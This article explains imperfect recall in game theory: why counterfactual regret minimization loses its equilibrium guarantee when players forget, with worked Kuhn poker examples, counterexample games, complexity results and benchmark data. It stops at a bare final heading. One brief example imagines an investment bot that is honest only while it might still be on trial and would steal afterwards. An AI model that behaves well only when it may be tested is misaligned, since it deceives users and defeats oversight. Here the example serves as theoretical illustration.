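# Imperfect Recall in Abstracted Games: Why Forgetting Information Can Break Equilibrium Guarantees

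## Hidden-information games, CFR and the assumption of perfect memory

In game theory, a player has perfect recall if she never forgets anything she has observed or any of her own moves during a play of the game. If she can forget some of this, the game has imperfect recall. The rules of real games hardly ever ask a player to forget. *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall*, by Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues, describes how theorists mostly set imperfect-recall games aside as oddities for forty years after the mathematician Harold Kuhn formalised the idea in 1953.

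Computer poker made forgetting a practical matter. A program cannot store a strategy for a game as large as Texas hold'em, so its designers write a smaller game, solve that, and play the solution in the real one. Often the easiest way to shrink the game is to let the player forget things. But the proof that the standard solving algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), approaches an equilibrium assumes perfect recall. Without that assumption, the results vary a great deal from game to game. The definitions and the proof help explain why, and a very small card game is enough to present both.

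### A poker game with three cards

Kuhn poker, named after its inventor, has two players and three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, which the other player cannot see. Player 1 (she) either passes or bets one more chip. If she passes, player 2 (he) may pass too, or bet. Whoever faces a bet either folds, giving up the pot, or calls by adding a chip, and then the higher card wins. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, list the five ways a hand can go:

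| Moves | Result |
| --- | --- |
| pass, pass | higher card wins 1 |
| pass, bet, fold | player 2 wins 1 |
| pass, bet, call | higher card wins 2 |
| bet, fold | player 1 wins 1 |
| bet, call | higher card wins 2 |

An extensive-form game is a game written as a tree like this one, with chance as an extra "player" who deals the cards, and with payoffs at the ends. A history is a path from the start of the tree to some point in it, such as "player 1 gets the 2, player 2 gets the 3, player 1 passes". Each of the six possible deals has four decision points, where a player must act, and five endings, so the whole tree has 24 decision points and 30 endings.

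The players can't tell all 24 decision points apart. When player 1 opens holding the 2, player 2 may hold the 1 or the 3, and player 1 has to act the same way in both cases. An information set is a group of histories that the player to move cannot distinguish. The same actions must be available at every history in the group, since otherwise the player could use the available actions to tell the histories apart. In Kuhn poker each information set contains two histories, one for each card the opponent might hold, so there are 12 information sets, six for each player.

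A public state is coarser than an information set. It contains all the histories consistent with what both players have openly seen, which in Kuhn poker is just the betting. For example, "player 1 passed and player 2 bet" is a public state with six histories, one for each deal, and these make up three of player 1's information sets. Poker is a bit unusual because every move is public. In some of the games discussed later, the moves themselves are hidden, and a public state can be enormous.

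### Strategies, equilibrium and exploitability

A behavioural strategy assigns a probability to each action at each information set. Player 1 has six information sets with two actions at each, so six numbers specify her strategy. For each card, they give the probability that she opens with a bet and the probability that she calls a bet after passing.

A player using a mixed strategy randomises only once, before the deal. The player draws a complete plan at random, which fixes an action for every information set, and follows it to the end. With six information sets and two actions at each, there are 2⁶ = 64 plans, so a mixed strategy takes 63 numbers to specify, while a behavioural strategy takes six. This gap grows exponentially with the number of information sets.

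A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Kuhn poker is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player wins exactly what the other loses. In such games equilibrium strategies are also safe, because each one guarantees its player at least a fixed result, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. In one equilibrium player 1 always bets the 3, bluffs with the 1 a third of the time and otherwise passes and folds to a bet, and passes with the 2, calling a bet two times in three. She loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, and no strategy guarantees her a better result, because moving first is a slight disadvantage.

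Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee when the opponent knows it. Suppose player 1 plays honestly, betting the 3, passing the other cards, and folding to any bet. An opponent who knows this bets after every pass and folds to every bet. Player 1 then wins one chip with the 3 and loses one chip with the 1 or the 2, for an average loss of 1/3 of a chip per hand. The best she can guarantee is an average loss of 1/18 of a chip, so the exploitability of the honest strategy is 1/3 − 1/18 = 5/18. *Regret Minimization in Games and the Development of Champion Multiplayer Computer Poker-Playing Agents* (Gibson, 2014) measures the exploitability of a pair of strategies by averaging what a best-responding opponent wins against each. That average is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium.

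### Perfect recall and Kuhn's theorem

The formal definition of perfect recall compares a player's past along different histories. For a history h, X(h) is the ordered list of information sets at which player i has acted, with the action she took at each. In *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012) define a game to have perfect recall if, for every player i, X(h) = X(h′) for any two histories h and h′ in the same information set of that player.

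This is easy to check in Kuhn poker. The information set at which player 1 holds the 2, has passed, and faces a bet contains two histories, and in both her list has the single entry "opening with the 2: pass". The list contains information sets as well as actions. A player who remembers all her moves but forgets a card she once looked at still has imperfect recall, because the card was part of the information set at which she made an earlier move.

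Absentmindedness, an extreme kind of forgetting, is excluded throughout. A player is absentminded if a single play of the game can bring her to the same information set twice, so that she doesn't know whether she has already made this decision. The standard example is a driver on a motorway who cannot remember whether he has already passed the first of two identical exits. Lanctot and colleagues exclude such games by requiring that no two histories on the same path share an information set. Every game with perfect recall meets this condition, but a game with imperfect recall may not. CFR's formulas need it because they refer to the single point at which a play passes through an information set.

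Kuhn proved in 1953 that in a game with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that earns the same expected payoff against every opponent, and vice versa. For example, suppose that whenever player 1 holds the 2, she tosses a coin between two plans. One is to bet (and to call, were she ever to pass and face a bet). The other is to pass and fold to a bet. The matching behavioural strategy opens with a bet half the time but always folds at the later information set, because only the pass-and-fold plan reaches it. The conversion keeps only the plans that agree with the player's past actions. This is possible because those actions are the same for every history in the information set. If the set mixed histories with different past actions, there might be no single probability that made the two strategies equivalent.

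The classical results about zero-sum games, including the existence of an equilibrium, concern mixed strategies, which assign a probability to every complete plan. Large games have too many plans to store these probabilities, so algorithms have to work with behavioural strategies instead. Kuhn's theorem lets the classical results carry over to behavioural strategies when players have perfect recall.

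### How CFR works

CFR plays the game against itself many times and uses regret to adjust each player's strategy. After T rounds, a player's regret is the most she could have earned by playing one fixed strategy against the strategies her opponent used, minus what she earned. An algorithm minimizes regret if regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows.

In principle a program could track the regret of every complete plan, of which each player has 64 in Kuhn poker. Larger games have far too many plans for this. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, introduced CFR, which keeps a separate regret for each action at each information set. In Kuhn poker that is 24 numbers for both players together.

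Each iteration begins by computing a counterfactual value for every information set. The value of an information set I is a sum over all the endings that the player can reach through I. Each ending contributes its payoff multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent bring play to I and the probability that play then runs from I to that ending. The value is called counterfactual because it leaves out the player's own probability of reaching I, as if she had been trying to get there.

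In this example, both players start by choosing each action with probability 1/2, and player 1 holds the 2, has passed, and now faces a bet.

- Player 2 holds the 1 or the 3. Each deal has probability 1/6 and he bets half the time, so each case has weight 1/12.
- Folding loses one chip in both cases, for a value of −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6.
- Calling wins two chips against the 1 and loses two against the 3, for a value of 0.
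- Her current half-and-half strategy has the value −1/12.

The counterfactual regret of an action is its value minus the value of the current strategy. Here that is +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding.

CFR then adds each action's regret to a running total. Regret matching sets the next strategy by giving each action with a positive total a probability proportional to that total, and the others zero. If no total is positive, all actions are equally likely. So on the next iteration player 1 always calls with the 2. An example with three actions shows the proportions better. In rock-paper-scissors, Neller and Lanctot have a player lose with rock against paper, which leaves a regret of 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. She then plays scissors and loses to rock, which adds 1, 2 and 0. The totals are now 1, 3 and 2, so she next plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/6,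 3/6 and 2/6.

Strategies produced in this way change abruptly from one iteration to the next. One iteration after the uniform start, player 2 bets after every pass whatever card he holds, and player 1 always opens with a bet when she has the 2, which she never does in equilibrium. The solution is therefore the average strategy over all iterations, which approaches an equilibrium, rather than the last strategy. Neller and Lanctot call this the most misunderstood point about the algorithm.

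When CFR averages a player's strategies, it weights each iteration's probabilities at an information set by how likely the player's own moves were to take her there in that iteration. Consider again the set where player 1 holds the 2, has passed and faces a bet. In the first iteration she passed with the 2 half the time and would then have called half the time. In the second she would always have called, but she now always opens with a bet, so her own moves never take her there and that iteration gets weight zero. Her average probability of calling after two iterations is (1/2 × 1/2 + 0 × 1) / (1/2 + 0) = 1/2. Her regrets at the set still change, because CFR does not weight them by her own probability of getting there.

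### From regret at each decision to an equilibrium

Nothing so far shows that small regrets at separate information sets add up to a good strategy for the whole game. The result that does this is an inequality. Write R for a player's total regret after T iterations, and R⁺(I, a) for the running total of counterfactual regret for action a at information set I, counted as zero if it is negative. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that, under perfect recall,

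R ≤ Σ_I max_a R⁺(I, a)

where the sum runs over all of the player's information sets. The total regret is at most the sum of the largest positive regrets, one from each set. So a program can work on every information set separately, ignoring the others, and still drive down the regret of the whole strategy.

The proof works upward from the end of the game. What a player could have gained by revising her play from an information set I onwards is at most what she could have gained by changing her action at I alone, plus what she could have gained by revising her play from the next information sets onwards. Applying the same bound to those sets, and then to the sets that follow them, leaves only single-action regrets.

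Zinkevich and colleagues invoke perfect recall twice, once for the claim that the information sets that can follow one action at I never overlap with those that can follow another, and once for the claim that the parts of the tree below two different successor sets never overlap. This keeps any set from entering the sum more than once. They also take a step without comment that seems at least as important. They multiply the probability that the opponent and the deal bring play to I by the probability that the opponent and the deal then bring it from I to the next set I′, and treat the product as the probability that the opponent and the deal bring play to I′. This is true if I′ can be reached only through I and one particular action. In Kuhn poker, for example, player 1 can face a bet with the 2 only if she earlier passed with the 2. Merging that set with another would create a second way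 to reach it.

Without perfect recall, the "probability" of reaching an information set, leaving out the player's own choices, can exceed 1. Gibson gives the example of a player who chooses between two actions at the start and then forgets which one she took. Her next information set contains both histories. Each history has probability 1 when her own choice is left out, so the total for the set is 2.

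Regret matching itself does not care about any of this. At a single information set it keeps the largest total regret below Δ√(A·T), where Δ is the difference between the player's best and worst payoffs and A is the number of actions, and Lanctot and colleagues note that this holds with or without perfect recall. Putting it into the inequality and dividing by T gives the bound for the whole game:

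R/T ≤ Δ · N · √A / √T

with N the number of the player's information sets and A now the largest number of actions at any of them. For Kuhn poker Δ is 4 (from losing two chips to winning two), N is 6 and A is 2, so the average regret is at most about 34/√T. After a million iterations that is 0.034 of a chip, and halving it takes four times as many iterations. This is a worst case, and a loose one. Gibson reports a tighter bound that replaces N by a smaller number, found by grouping the information sets that share the same earlier actions of the player and adding up the square roots of the group sizes. For player 1 in Kuhn poker this turns 6 into 2√3, or about 3.5. The grouping relies on perfect recall too, since every history in a set must have the same earlier actions behind it.

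If both players' average regrets are at most ε in a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching strategies. Player 1's average regret is what her best fixed strategy would have earned per round against the opponent's sequence of strategies, minus what she actually earned. A fixed strategy earns the same on average against that sequence as it does against the opponent's *average* strategy. The same holds for player 2. When the two regrets are added, the actual earnings cancel because the game is zero-sum, leaving the sum of what the two best responses win against the average strategies, which is therefore at most 2ε. With the figures above, a million iterations of CFR on Kuhn poker end within 0.068 of a chip of equilibrium.

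Waugh and colleagues point out that the convergence proof also relies on playing against the average strategy being the same as playing against the sequence of strategies, and that averaging behavioural strategies has this property only under perfect recall. This is because the averaging weights are the player's own probabilities of reaching the information set. If the set contains histories with different pasts, each history has its own probability, so there is no single weight to use.

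(A separate caveat has nothing to do with memory. The argument assumes that both players update at the same time, and many fast implementations update them in turn. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) cites an example by Farina and colleagues in which updating in turn leaves both players with zero regret and yet with highly exploitable strategies. The paper repairs the link with an extra term, and shows that CFR and its faster variant CFR+ still converge.)

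### Why programs forget on purpose

CFR keeps a few numbers in memory for every information set, so the number of information sets determines whether a game is solvable. Under perfect recall that number grows exponentially with the length of the game, because a player may base each decision on everything she has done before, as Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský (2018) explain in *Constructing Imperfect Recall Abstractions to Solve Large Extensive-Form Games*. In a longer version of Kuhn poker, where each player draws a card from a fresh deck in every round, a player has seen one of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of cards after ten rounds. She needs a separate information set for each, even without counting the bets. If she remembered only the sum of her cards, there would be 21 cases, from 10 to 30.

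Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which every bet size is fixed, has about 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets, and Waugh and colleagues estimate that storing one strategy would take petabytes. Designers therefore use an information abstraction, a copy of the game with the same moves and payoffs but with some information sets merged. The player must play the same way everywhere in a merged set. After solving the smaller game, the program plays the real one by looking up which merged set it is in.

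Merging information sets doesn't always cause forgetting, as two abstractions of Kuhn poker show. Both merge only player 1's sets. In the first, she sees only "low" (the 1 or the 2) or "3" throughout the hand. In the second, she sees her exact card when she first acts, but if she passes and then faces a bet, she no longer knows which card it was.

| Version | Player 1, opening | Player 1, facing a bet | Player 2 | Total | Numbers CFR stores | Perfect recall |
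| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full game | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | yes |
| Never tells 1 from 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 20 | yes |
| Forgets her card after passing | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 20 | no |

The two small versions are the same size. In the "low or 3" version, she cannot bluff with the 1 without also betting the 2, but she forgets nothing because she never knew which low card she held. All histories in a merged set share the same list of her earlier information sets and actions, such as "opening with a low card: pass". In the forgetful version, the single information set where she faces a bet contains histories with three different lists: "opening with the 1: pass", "opening with the 2: pass" and "opening with the 3: pass". Because these lists differ, the forgetful version does not have perfect recall.

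CFR treats the forgetful player differently from the first iteration. At a merged set, the counterfactual regrets are the sums of the regrets at the original sets. When everyone plays uniformly, the regret for calling is −1/12 with the 1, +1/12 with the 2 and +1/4 with the 3. In the full game, the next strategy calls with the 2 and the 3 and folds the 1, which is right because calling with the 1 loses two chips instead of one. In the forgetful version, the negative regret for the 1 is outweighed in the total of +1/4, so player 1 calls with every card on the next iteration.

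Designers use imperfect recall because it can make an abstract game much smaller. With perfect recall, every early distinction multiplies the number of cases in all later rounds. Gibson gives an example from abstractions of hold'em, in which the possible hands are sorted into five groups in each of four betting rounds. If the player remembers her earlier groups, the rounds have 5, 25, 125 and 625 cases. If she remembers only the current group, each round has five, and the whole abstract game shrinks from 3.6 million information sets to about 32,000. A designer can use the saved memory to describe the current hand in much finer detail. Waugh and colleagues argue that this is usually the better use of memory, since the latest information tends to matter most and most of the decision points in a large game come late.

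An abstraction can fail in two ways. First, its equilibrium may be a poor strategy in the full game. This can happen even with perfect recall, and Gibson notes known cases in which refining an abstraction made its equilibrium *more* exploitable in the full game. Second, CFR may fail to solve the abstract game itself. With perfect recall, it provably finds an equilibrium of that game, but this guarantee no longer holds when the player forgets information.

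## Two small games in which forgetting breaks the guarantee

CFR can fail on games small enough to work through by hand. In each of the two games below, player 1 has one information set at which she has forgotten something she knew earlier. The two-pick game has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies, so CFR has nothing to converge to. The deadlock game has an equilibrium, but CFR does not find it.

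### The two-pick game

Player 1 picks L or R. She then picks L or R again, but she has forgotten her first pick. Player 2 picks l or r without seeing either of hers. The payoffs to player 1, which player 2 pays, are:

| Player 1's picks | Player 2 picks l | Player 2 picks r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L, then L | −1 | +1 |
| R, then R | +1 | −1 |
| two different letters | −M | −M |

The penalty M is at least 2, so player 1 wants to pick the same letter twice without player 2 knowing which letter it will be.

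Her behavioural strategy consists of two numbers, the probability p that she picks L first and the probability q that she picks L second. Her picks differ with probability m = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. She earns 1 − p − q − Mm if player 2 picks l, and p + q − 1 − Mm if he picks r. An opponent who knows p and q can therefore hold her to

−|p + q − 1| − Mm

Always picking L guarantees her −1, and she cannot guarantee more. To see why, suppose p + q is at most 1 (the other case is symmetric). She does better than −1 only if Mm is smaller than p + q. But m = p + q − 2pq, and 4pq is at most (p + q)², which is at most p + q. So 2m is at least p + q, and since M is at least 2, Mm is also at least p + q.

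But Player 2 cannot hold her to −1. If he picks l with probability z, she earns 1 − 2z by always picking L and 2z − 1 by always picking R, and one of these is at least 0. The best he can do is pick l with probability 1/2, which holds her to 0.

These two numbers rule out an equilibrium in behavioural strategies. In an equilibrium, player 1 would have to earn at least 0, because whatever player 2 does, she has a reply that earns at least that much. She would also have to earn at most −1, because whatever she does, player 2 has a reply that holds her to that.

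Player 1 can close the gap with a mixed strategy. Before play starts, she tosses a coin to choose between the plans "L both times" and "R both times". Her picks then always match, player 2 can't predict the letter, and player 1 earns 0. But this works only because she knows at her second pick which plan she drew, which tells her what she picked first. In *Solving Extensive-Form Games Using Imperfect Recall Abstractions*, Čermák (2018) objects to mixed strategies in general because they let a player act on information that she should no longer have. He raises the objection when discussing a game that Wichardt published in 2008 to show that an equilibrium need not exist. In that game, as in the two-pick game, player 1 moves twice and forgets her first move, and player 2 cannot see what she did.

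### CFR never leaves the starting point

Now let M = 10 and run CFR from its usual start, with every action equally likely.

- At her first pick, L leads to a mismatch half the time, which costs 10. The other half of the time it leads to L, L, which earns 0 on average against a coin-tossing player 2. So L is worth −5, and so is R. Both regrets are zero.
- At her second pick, the information set contains two histories, "she picked L" and "she picked R". CFR leaves out her own probability of getting there, so each has weight 1. Picking L is worth 0 after L and −10 after R, a total of −10. Picking R is worth −10 after L and 0 after R, again −10. Both regrets are zero.
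- For player 2, l and r both earn 5 on average, so his regrets are zero too.

Because none of the totals is positive, regret matching keeps all actions equally likely, and every later iteration is identical to this one. Player 1 earns −5 in each iteration (−M/2 in general), although she could guarantee −1. Always picking L against this coin-tossing opponent would have earned her 0, so her average regret stays at 5 however long CFR runs. The inequality that makes CFR work under perfect recall would bound her total regret by zero.

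A slightly uneven start would break the exact tie, but a more general problem would remain. Suppose player 2 picks l with probability z. At player 1's second pick, L is worth (1 − 2z) − M and R is worth −M + (2z − 1). The difference is 2(1 − 2z), which does not depend on M. Even if player 1 has picked L first in every iteration so far, the regrets at her second pick do not reflect that she would lose 10 by picking R. Čermák ran CFR on a closely related game and found that it did not converge to reasonable strategies.

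That related game also appears in *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues, 2016). Player 1 again moves twice and forgets her first move, and one payoff depends on a number x. For any x above 2, there is a pair of strategies with no counterfactual regret anywhere, in which player 1 mixes evenly at both moves and player 2 does not randomise. The best payoff player 1 can guarantee is −1, but her loss with these strategies grows without limit as x increases. Bošanský and colleagues attribute the failure to a merged information set in which the same action is good in one history and bad in another. They add that a designer cannot generally avoid such conflicts or easily detect them.

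Čermák uses the game to show where the theory of regret minimization fails. Two plans that coordinate the moves each earn 0, but the behavioural strategy halfway between them earns −x/2. The same happens in the two-pick game, where the average of "always L" and "always R" is a coin toss at each pick and earns −M/2. Because the average of two strategies can be much worse than both, the player's loss is not a convex function of her behavioural strategy. The convergence proofs for regret minimization require this convexity.

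### The deadlock game

The second example comes from Lanctot and colleagues. Chance draws one of the letters a, b, d and e with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether the letter is in the group {a, b} or in the group {d, e}. She can pass, which ends the game with a payoff of 0, or continue. Player 2, who sees everything, can then pass or continue. If he continues, player 1 chooses l or r, but by now she has forgotten which group the letter was in. The payoffs to player 1 depend on a number ξ between 0 and 1:

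| Letter | Player 2 passes | Player 1 ends with l | Player 1 ends with r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | −ξ | −1 | +1 |
| b | +ξ | +1 | −1 |
| d | +ξ | −1 | +1 |
| e | −ξ | +1 | −1 |

Player 1 has three information sets: I1 for the group {a, b}, I2 for {d, e}, and I3 for the final choice. CFR again starts with every action equally likely.

1. In the first iteration all of player 1's regrets are zero. At I3 the four letters are equally likely and their payoffs cancel. At I1 and I2, continuing is worth 0, the same as passing. Player 2's regrets are not zero. If he continues he expects 0, so he would rather pass after a and e, where passing earns him ξ, and continue after b and d, where passing costs him ξ. From the next iteration on he does exactly that.
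2. In the second iteration play can reach I3 only after b or d. These are equally likely and have opposite payoffs, so the regrets at I3 stay at zero. Continuing at I1 is now worth −ξ/4: after a she loses ξ, and after b she reaches I3 and gets 0 on average. Continuing at I2 is worth −ξ/4 for the same reason. So passing gains a positive regret at both sets.
3. From the third iteration on player 1 always passes. Player 2's regrets stop changing, because player 1's moves never bring play to him. At I3, CFR still gives b and d equal weight, since it leaves out the fact that player 1 now passes. Nothing changes after this.

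Player 1 earns 0 per game from here on. She could instead pass at I1, continue at I2 and then choose r. She would win 1 after d and lose ξ after e, for an average of (1 − ξ)/4 per game. With ξ = 1/2, that average is 1/8, and her average regret approaches 1/8 instead of zero.

Unlike the two-pick game, this one has an equilibrium, in which both players always pass. If player 2 always passes, continuing wins and loses ξ equally often, so player 1 can do no better than 0. If player 1 always passes, player 2 cannot change the result. CFR finds the right strategy for player 1, since passing guarantees her 0, the value of the game. But it finds the wrong strategy for player 2, although he never forgets anything. His strategy loses (1 − ξ)/4 to an opponent who passes at I1, continues at I2 and then chooses r. An opponent who could remember the group would win twice as much by also continuing at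 I1 and choosing l there. Player 2 had no reason to correct his strategy during training because the forgetful player 1 he trained against never exploited it.

Lanctot and colleagues proved that CFR tolerates forgetting under certain conditions. They built the game to violate only one of these, that the opponent cannot tell the merged situations apart. They note that a similar deadlock can arise when the opponent cannot tell these situations apart but chance makes them unequally likely.

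### Good plans that need two changes at once

In both games player 1 has a better plan, but it differs from her current one at two information sets, and neither change pays on its own. Here is what she earns in each case, against the strategy that player 2 settles on, with M = 10 and ξ = 1/2:

| Game | Where CFR stops | One change | The other change | Both changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
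| Two-pick | −5 | −5 (first pick always L) | −5 (second pick always L) | 0 |
| Deadlock | 0 | −1/8 (continue at I2) | 0 (choose r at I3) | +1/8 |

CFR updates every information set in every iteration, but it computes each update as if the player's strategy at the others stayed fixed. Under perfect recall this is enough, because the last decision can improve by itself. If player 1 could remember her first pick, the regret for picking L the second time would be +5 after L and −5 after R. These regrets would belong to separate information sets, so she would soon learn to match. Merging the sets adds the two regrets, which gives zero. The same thing happens in the second iteration of the deadlock game. The regret for r would be +1/4 if she remembered the group {d, e} and −1/4 if she remembered {a, b}, and these also sum to zero.

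In the two-pick game, player 1 earns −M(p + q − 2pq) against a coin-tossing player 2. Plotted over p and q, this payoff is a surface with a saddle at p = q = 1/2. From the saddle, changing only p or only q leaves the payoff the same. The payoff rises only if p and q move together, towards "always L" or "always R", so a method that checks p and q separately finds no improvement.

### Why the problem is hard in general

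No one knows a fast algorithm that finds the best coordinated plan for forgetful players in general. Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that computing the best guarantee for a player with imperfect recall is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The result holds even if the game is zero-sum, the opponent has perfect recall and there are no chance moves.

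Their proof, which Čermák sets out, turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a game. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₃ or x₄", and the question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies all of them. In the game, the opponent secretly picks a clause. The forgetful player then sets the three variables in that clause to true or false, one after another. Each time, she knows only which variable she is setting and has forgotten which ones came before. She wins a fixed prize if the clause comes out true. Since she must treat a variable the same way wherever it appears, a plan for the game is exactly an assignment of values in the puzzle, and she can guarantee the prize only if the puzzle has a solution. With n clauses the game has only 8n endings, so the difficulty doesn't come from the size of the game tree.

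Even deciding whether a game with imperfect recall has an equilibrium in behavioural strategies is NP-hard. The proof adds a step that resembles the two-pick game. The opponent must pick the clause twice without remembering her first pick, and she loses n³ if the picks differ.

Sometimes an exact solution cannot be written down as fractions. Čermák gives another of Koller and Megiddo's games, in which a forgetful player again picks L or R twice while her opponent secretly chooses one of three payoff rules. She receives 3 for L, L under one rule, 3 for R, R under another, and 1 for a mismatch under the remaining one. Her best strategy makes all three rules equally good for her:

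3pq = 3(1 − p)(1 − q) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The first equation gives q = 1 − p, and substituting this into the second gives p(1 − p) = 1/5. So p is (5 + √5)/10 or (5 − √5)/10, about 0.724 or 0.276, and she can guarantee 0.6. The payoffs are all whole numbers, but the probabilities are irrational because the probability of a matching pair is a product of two unknowns. In a two-player game with perfect recall and rational payoffs, some best strategy always has rational probabilities.

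Bošanský and colleagues approximate the best guarantee by branch and bound, which repeatedly splits the space of strategies and discards the parts that cannot contain the best one. The search may take exponentially long, but it typically solved randomly generated games with up to 5,000 states within a few minutes.

Another solution is to allow mixed strategies after all. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, point out that a forgetful player is equivalent to a team whose members cannot talk during play. In the two-pick game, two teammates would each pick a letter and would want to agree on it in advance. The paper also gives a signalling game in which such an agreement helps the team even more in relative terms. Chance draws a bit and shows it to one teammate, who announces a bit to everybody. The other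 teammate and the opponent then both guess the drawn bit. The team wins 1 if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong, and otherwise loses 1. Without an agreement the team can guarantee only −1/2, because any announcement that helps the teammate also helps the opponent. If the teammates toss a coin beforehand to decide whether the announcement will be true or false, the teammate always guesses right, the opponent can only guess at random, and the value rises to 0.

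If players always know how many moves have gone by, a game with imperfect recall can be turned into an equivalent game with perfect recall, on which CFR works again. The new game may be exponentially larger. A more compact version has a size of roughly |H|(b + 1)^(k+1), where |H| is the number of histories, b is the largest number of actions at any decision, and k measures how much the players can forget. The method is quick when k is small, but the problem remains hard for general games. If both players can forget, computing the best guarantee in mixed strategies is complete for Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that a fast algorithm could solve if it could consult a solver for NP problems. For behavioural strategies, it is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, which covers questions of the form "is there a plan that works against every reply?".

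### How much forgetting can cost

In the two-pick game, forgetting lowers the payoff player 1 can guarantee from 0 to −1. If she remembered her first pick, she could guarantee 0 by tossing a coin to choose a letter and then repeating it. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) study this loss in general in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*. For games whose payoffs are never negative, they define the value of recall as what a player earns if she remembers everything she once knew, divided by what she earns in the original game.

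For a player without opponents, the ratio is 1 unless the game involves chance or absentmindedness. She can decide on a plan in advance, and a fixed plan needs no memory. The same holds in the two-pick game if player 2's strategy is fixed and known. If he always picks l, player 1 picks R twice. She needs memory only because her picks must be both unpredictable to player 2 and consistent with each other.

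In games with chance moves, forgetting can lower a player's payoff even without an opponent. In an example from Berker and colleagues, chance draws one of n numbers and shows it to the player. She must name the number twice to win 1, but by the second time she has forgotten it. She wins with probability 1/n, whereas she would always win if she remembered, so the value of recall, the ratio of her payoff with memory to her payoff without it, is n. Berker and colleagues prove that, without absentmindedness, this ratio cannot exceed a bound computed from how widely the chance moves branch, and the example reaches that bound.

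Absentmindedness can lower a player's payoff far more. Suppose a player must choose L in the first half of n rounds and R in the second half, but forgets everything after each round. Her best strategy is to toss a coin each round, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For ten rounds that is 1 in 1,024, while a player with memory would always succeed. Computing the value of recall is NP-hard, even for a single player.

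Outside zero-sum games, memory can also hurt a player. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot that offers a free trial before it handles any money. If the bot cannot remember whether the trial is over, cheating is risky because the customer may still be testing it, so it behaves honestly and the customer can trust it. With perfect recall, it would behave honestly during the trial and steal the money afterwards. The customer foresees this and doesn't invest, which leaves both worse off. In a two-player zero-sum game, better memory can never lower what a player can guarantee, because she is free to ignore what she remembers.

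### Settling for a local optimum

Because the best plan is so hard to find, researchers often look for something weaker. In a *CDT equilibrium* (named after causal decision theory), no player gains by deviating at a single decision while keeping to her strategy everywhere else. Every Nash equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, but some CDT equilibria are not Nash equilibria. CFR stops at a CDT equilibrium in both the two-pick game and the deadlock game, so the weaker concept does not rule out the bad outcomes described above.

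Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested how well algorithms achieve this weaker goal in practice. They generated 61 single-player problems, with chance in place of an opponent. In some, an AI agent cannot tell whether it is in a simulated test or the real world, and does not remember earlier tests. Others resemble Battleship, except that the player remembers her hits but forgets her misses. The rest are random trees. Many involve absentmindedness.

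Maximising the payoff in such a problem means maximising a polynomial in the action probabilities, like the saddle-shaped one above. Tewolde and colleagues therefore compared a commercial optimiser, Gurobi, which searches for the true maximum, with methods that climb from a starting point until no small step raises the payoff. The climbing methods included gradient descent, its variant AMSGrad, and the regret matching rule that CFR uses at each information set. Each run was limited to four hours (12 for three of the largest problems) and 6,000 iterations. The climbing methods started from 12 random strategies, and the results are medians.

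| Algorithm | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it had the best payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

(Regret matching+ resets negative regret totals to zero. Several algorithms can tie for the best payoff.)

Gurobi converged on only 17 of the 61 problems, none of them with more than about 100,000 nodes. On a simulation problem with 540,000 nodes, Gurobi's best strategy after four hours earned 6.41, while regret matching+ reached 8.54 in 19 seconds. AMSGrad converged more often than regret matching, but quite often to a lower payoff. Its result on each problem was also the best of 27 parameter settings, while regret matching has no parameters to tune.

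Instead of using CFR itself, Tewolde and colleagues treat each information set as a separate player and weight its histories by their actual probabilities, including the player's own choices. CFR's values assume that the player was trying to reach the information set, and they argue that this makes little sense once she can forget how she got there or may visit the set several times. In the two-pick game against a coin-tossing player 2, L's advantage over R at the second pick is M(2p − 1) under their weighting and 0 under CFR's. If player 1 is more likely to pick L first, the penalty now pushes her second pick towards L too. If she is equally likely to pick L or R first, the second pick is still a tie, and the game still has no equilibrium when player 2 adapts.

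The climbing methods can also stop below the maximum. On a random problem with about 7,000 nodes, Gurobi needed 25 minutes to find the best payoff, 0.53. Gradient descent stopped at 0.49 within seconds, and regret matching at 0.50. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed problems on which all the climbing methods almost always end up arbitrarily far below the maximum. On another problem they constructed, regret matching overshoots in its first step and gets stuck at the minimum, while gradient descent finds the maximum.

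In these problems, forgetting is part of the task. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with abstraction, where the designer decides what the player forgets. The designer may therefore be able to choose information whose loss does no harm.

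## Die-roll poker: forgetting at no cost or at a bounded cost

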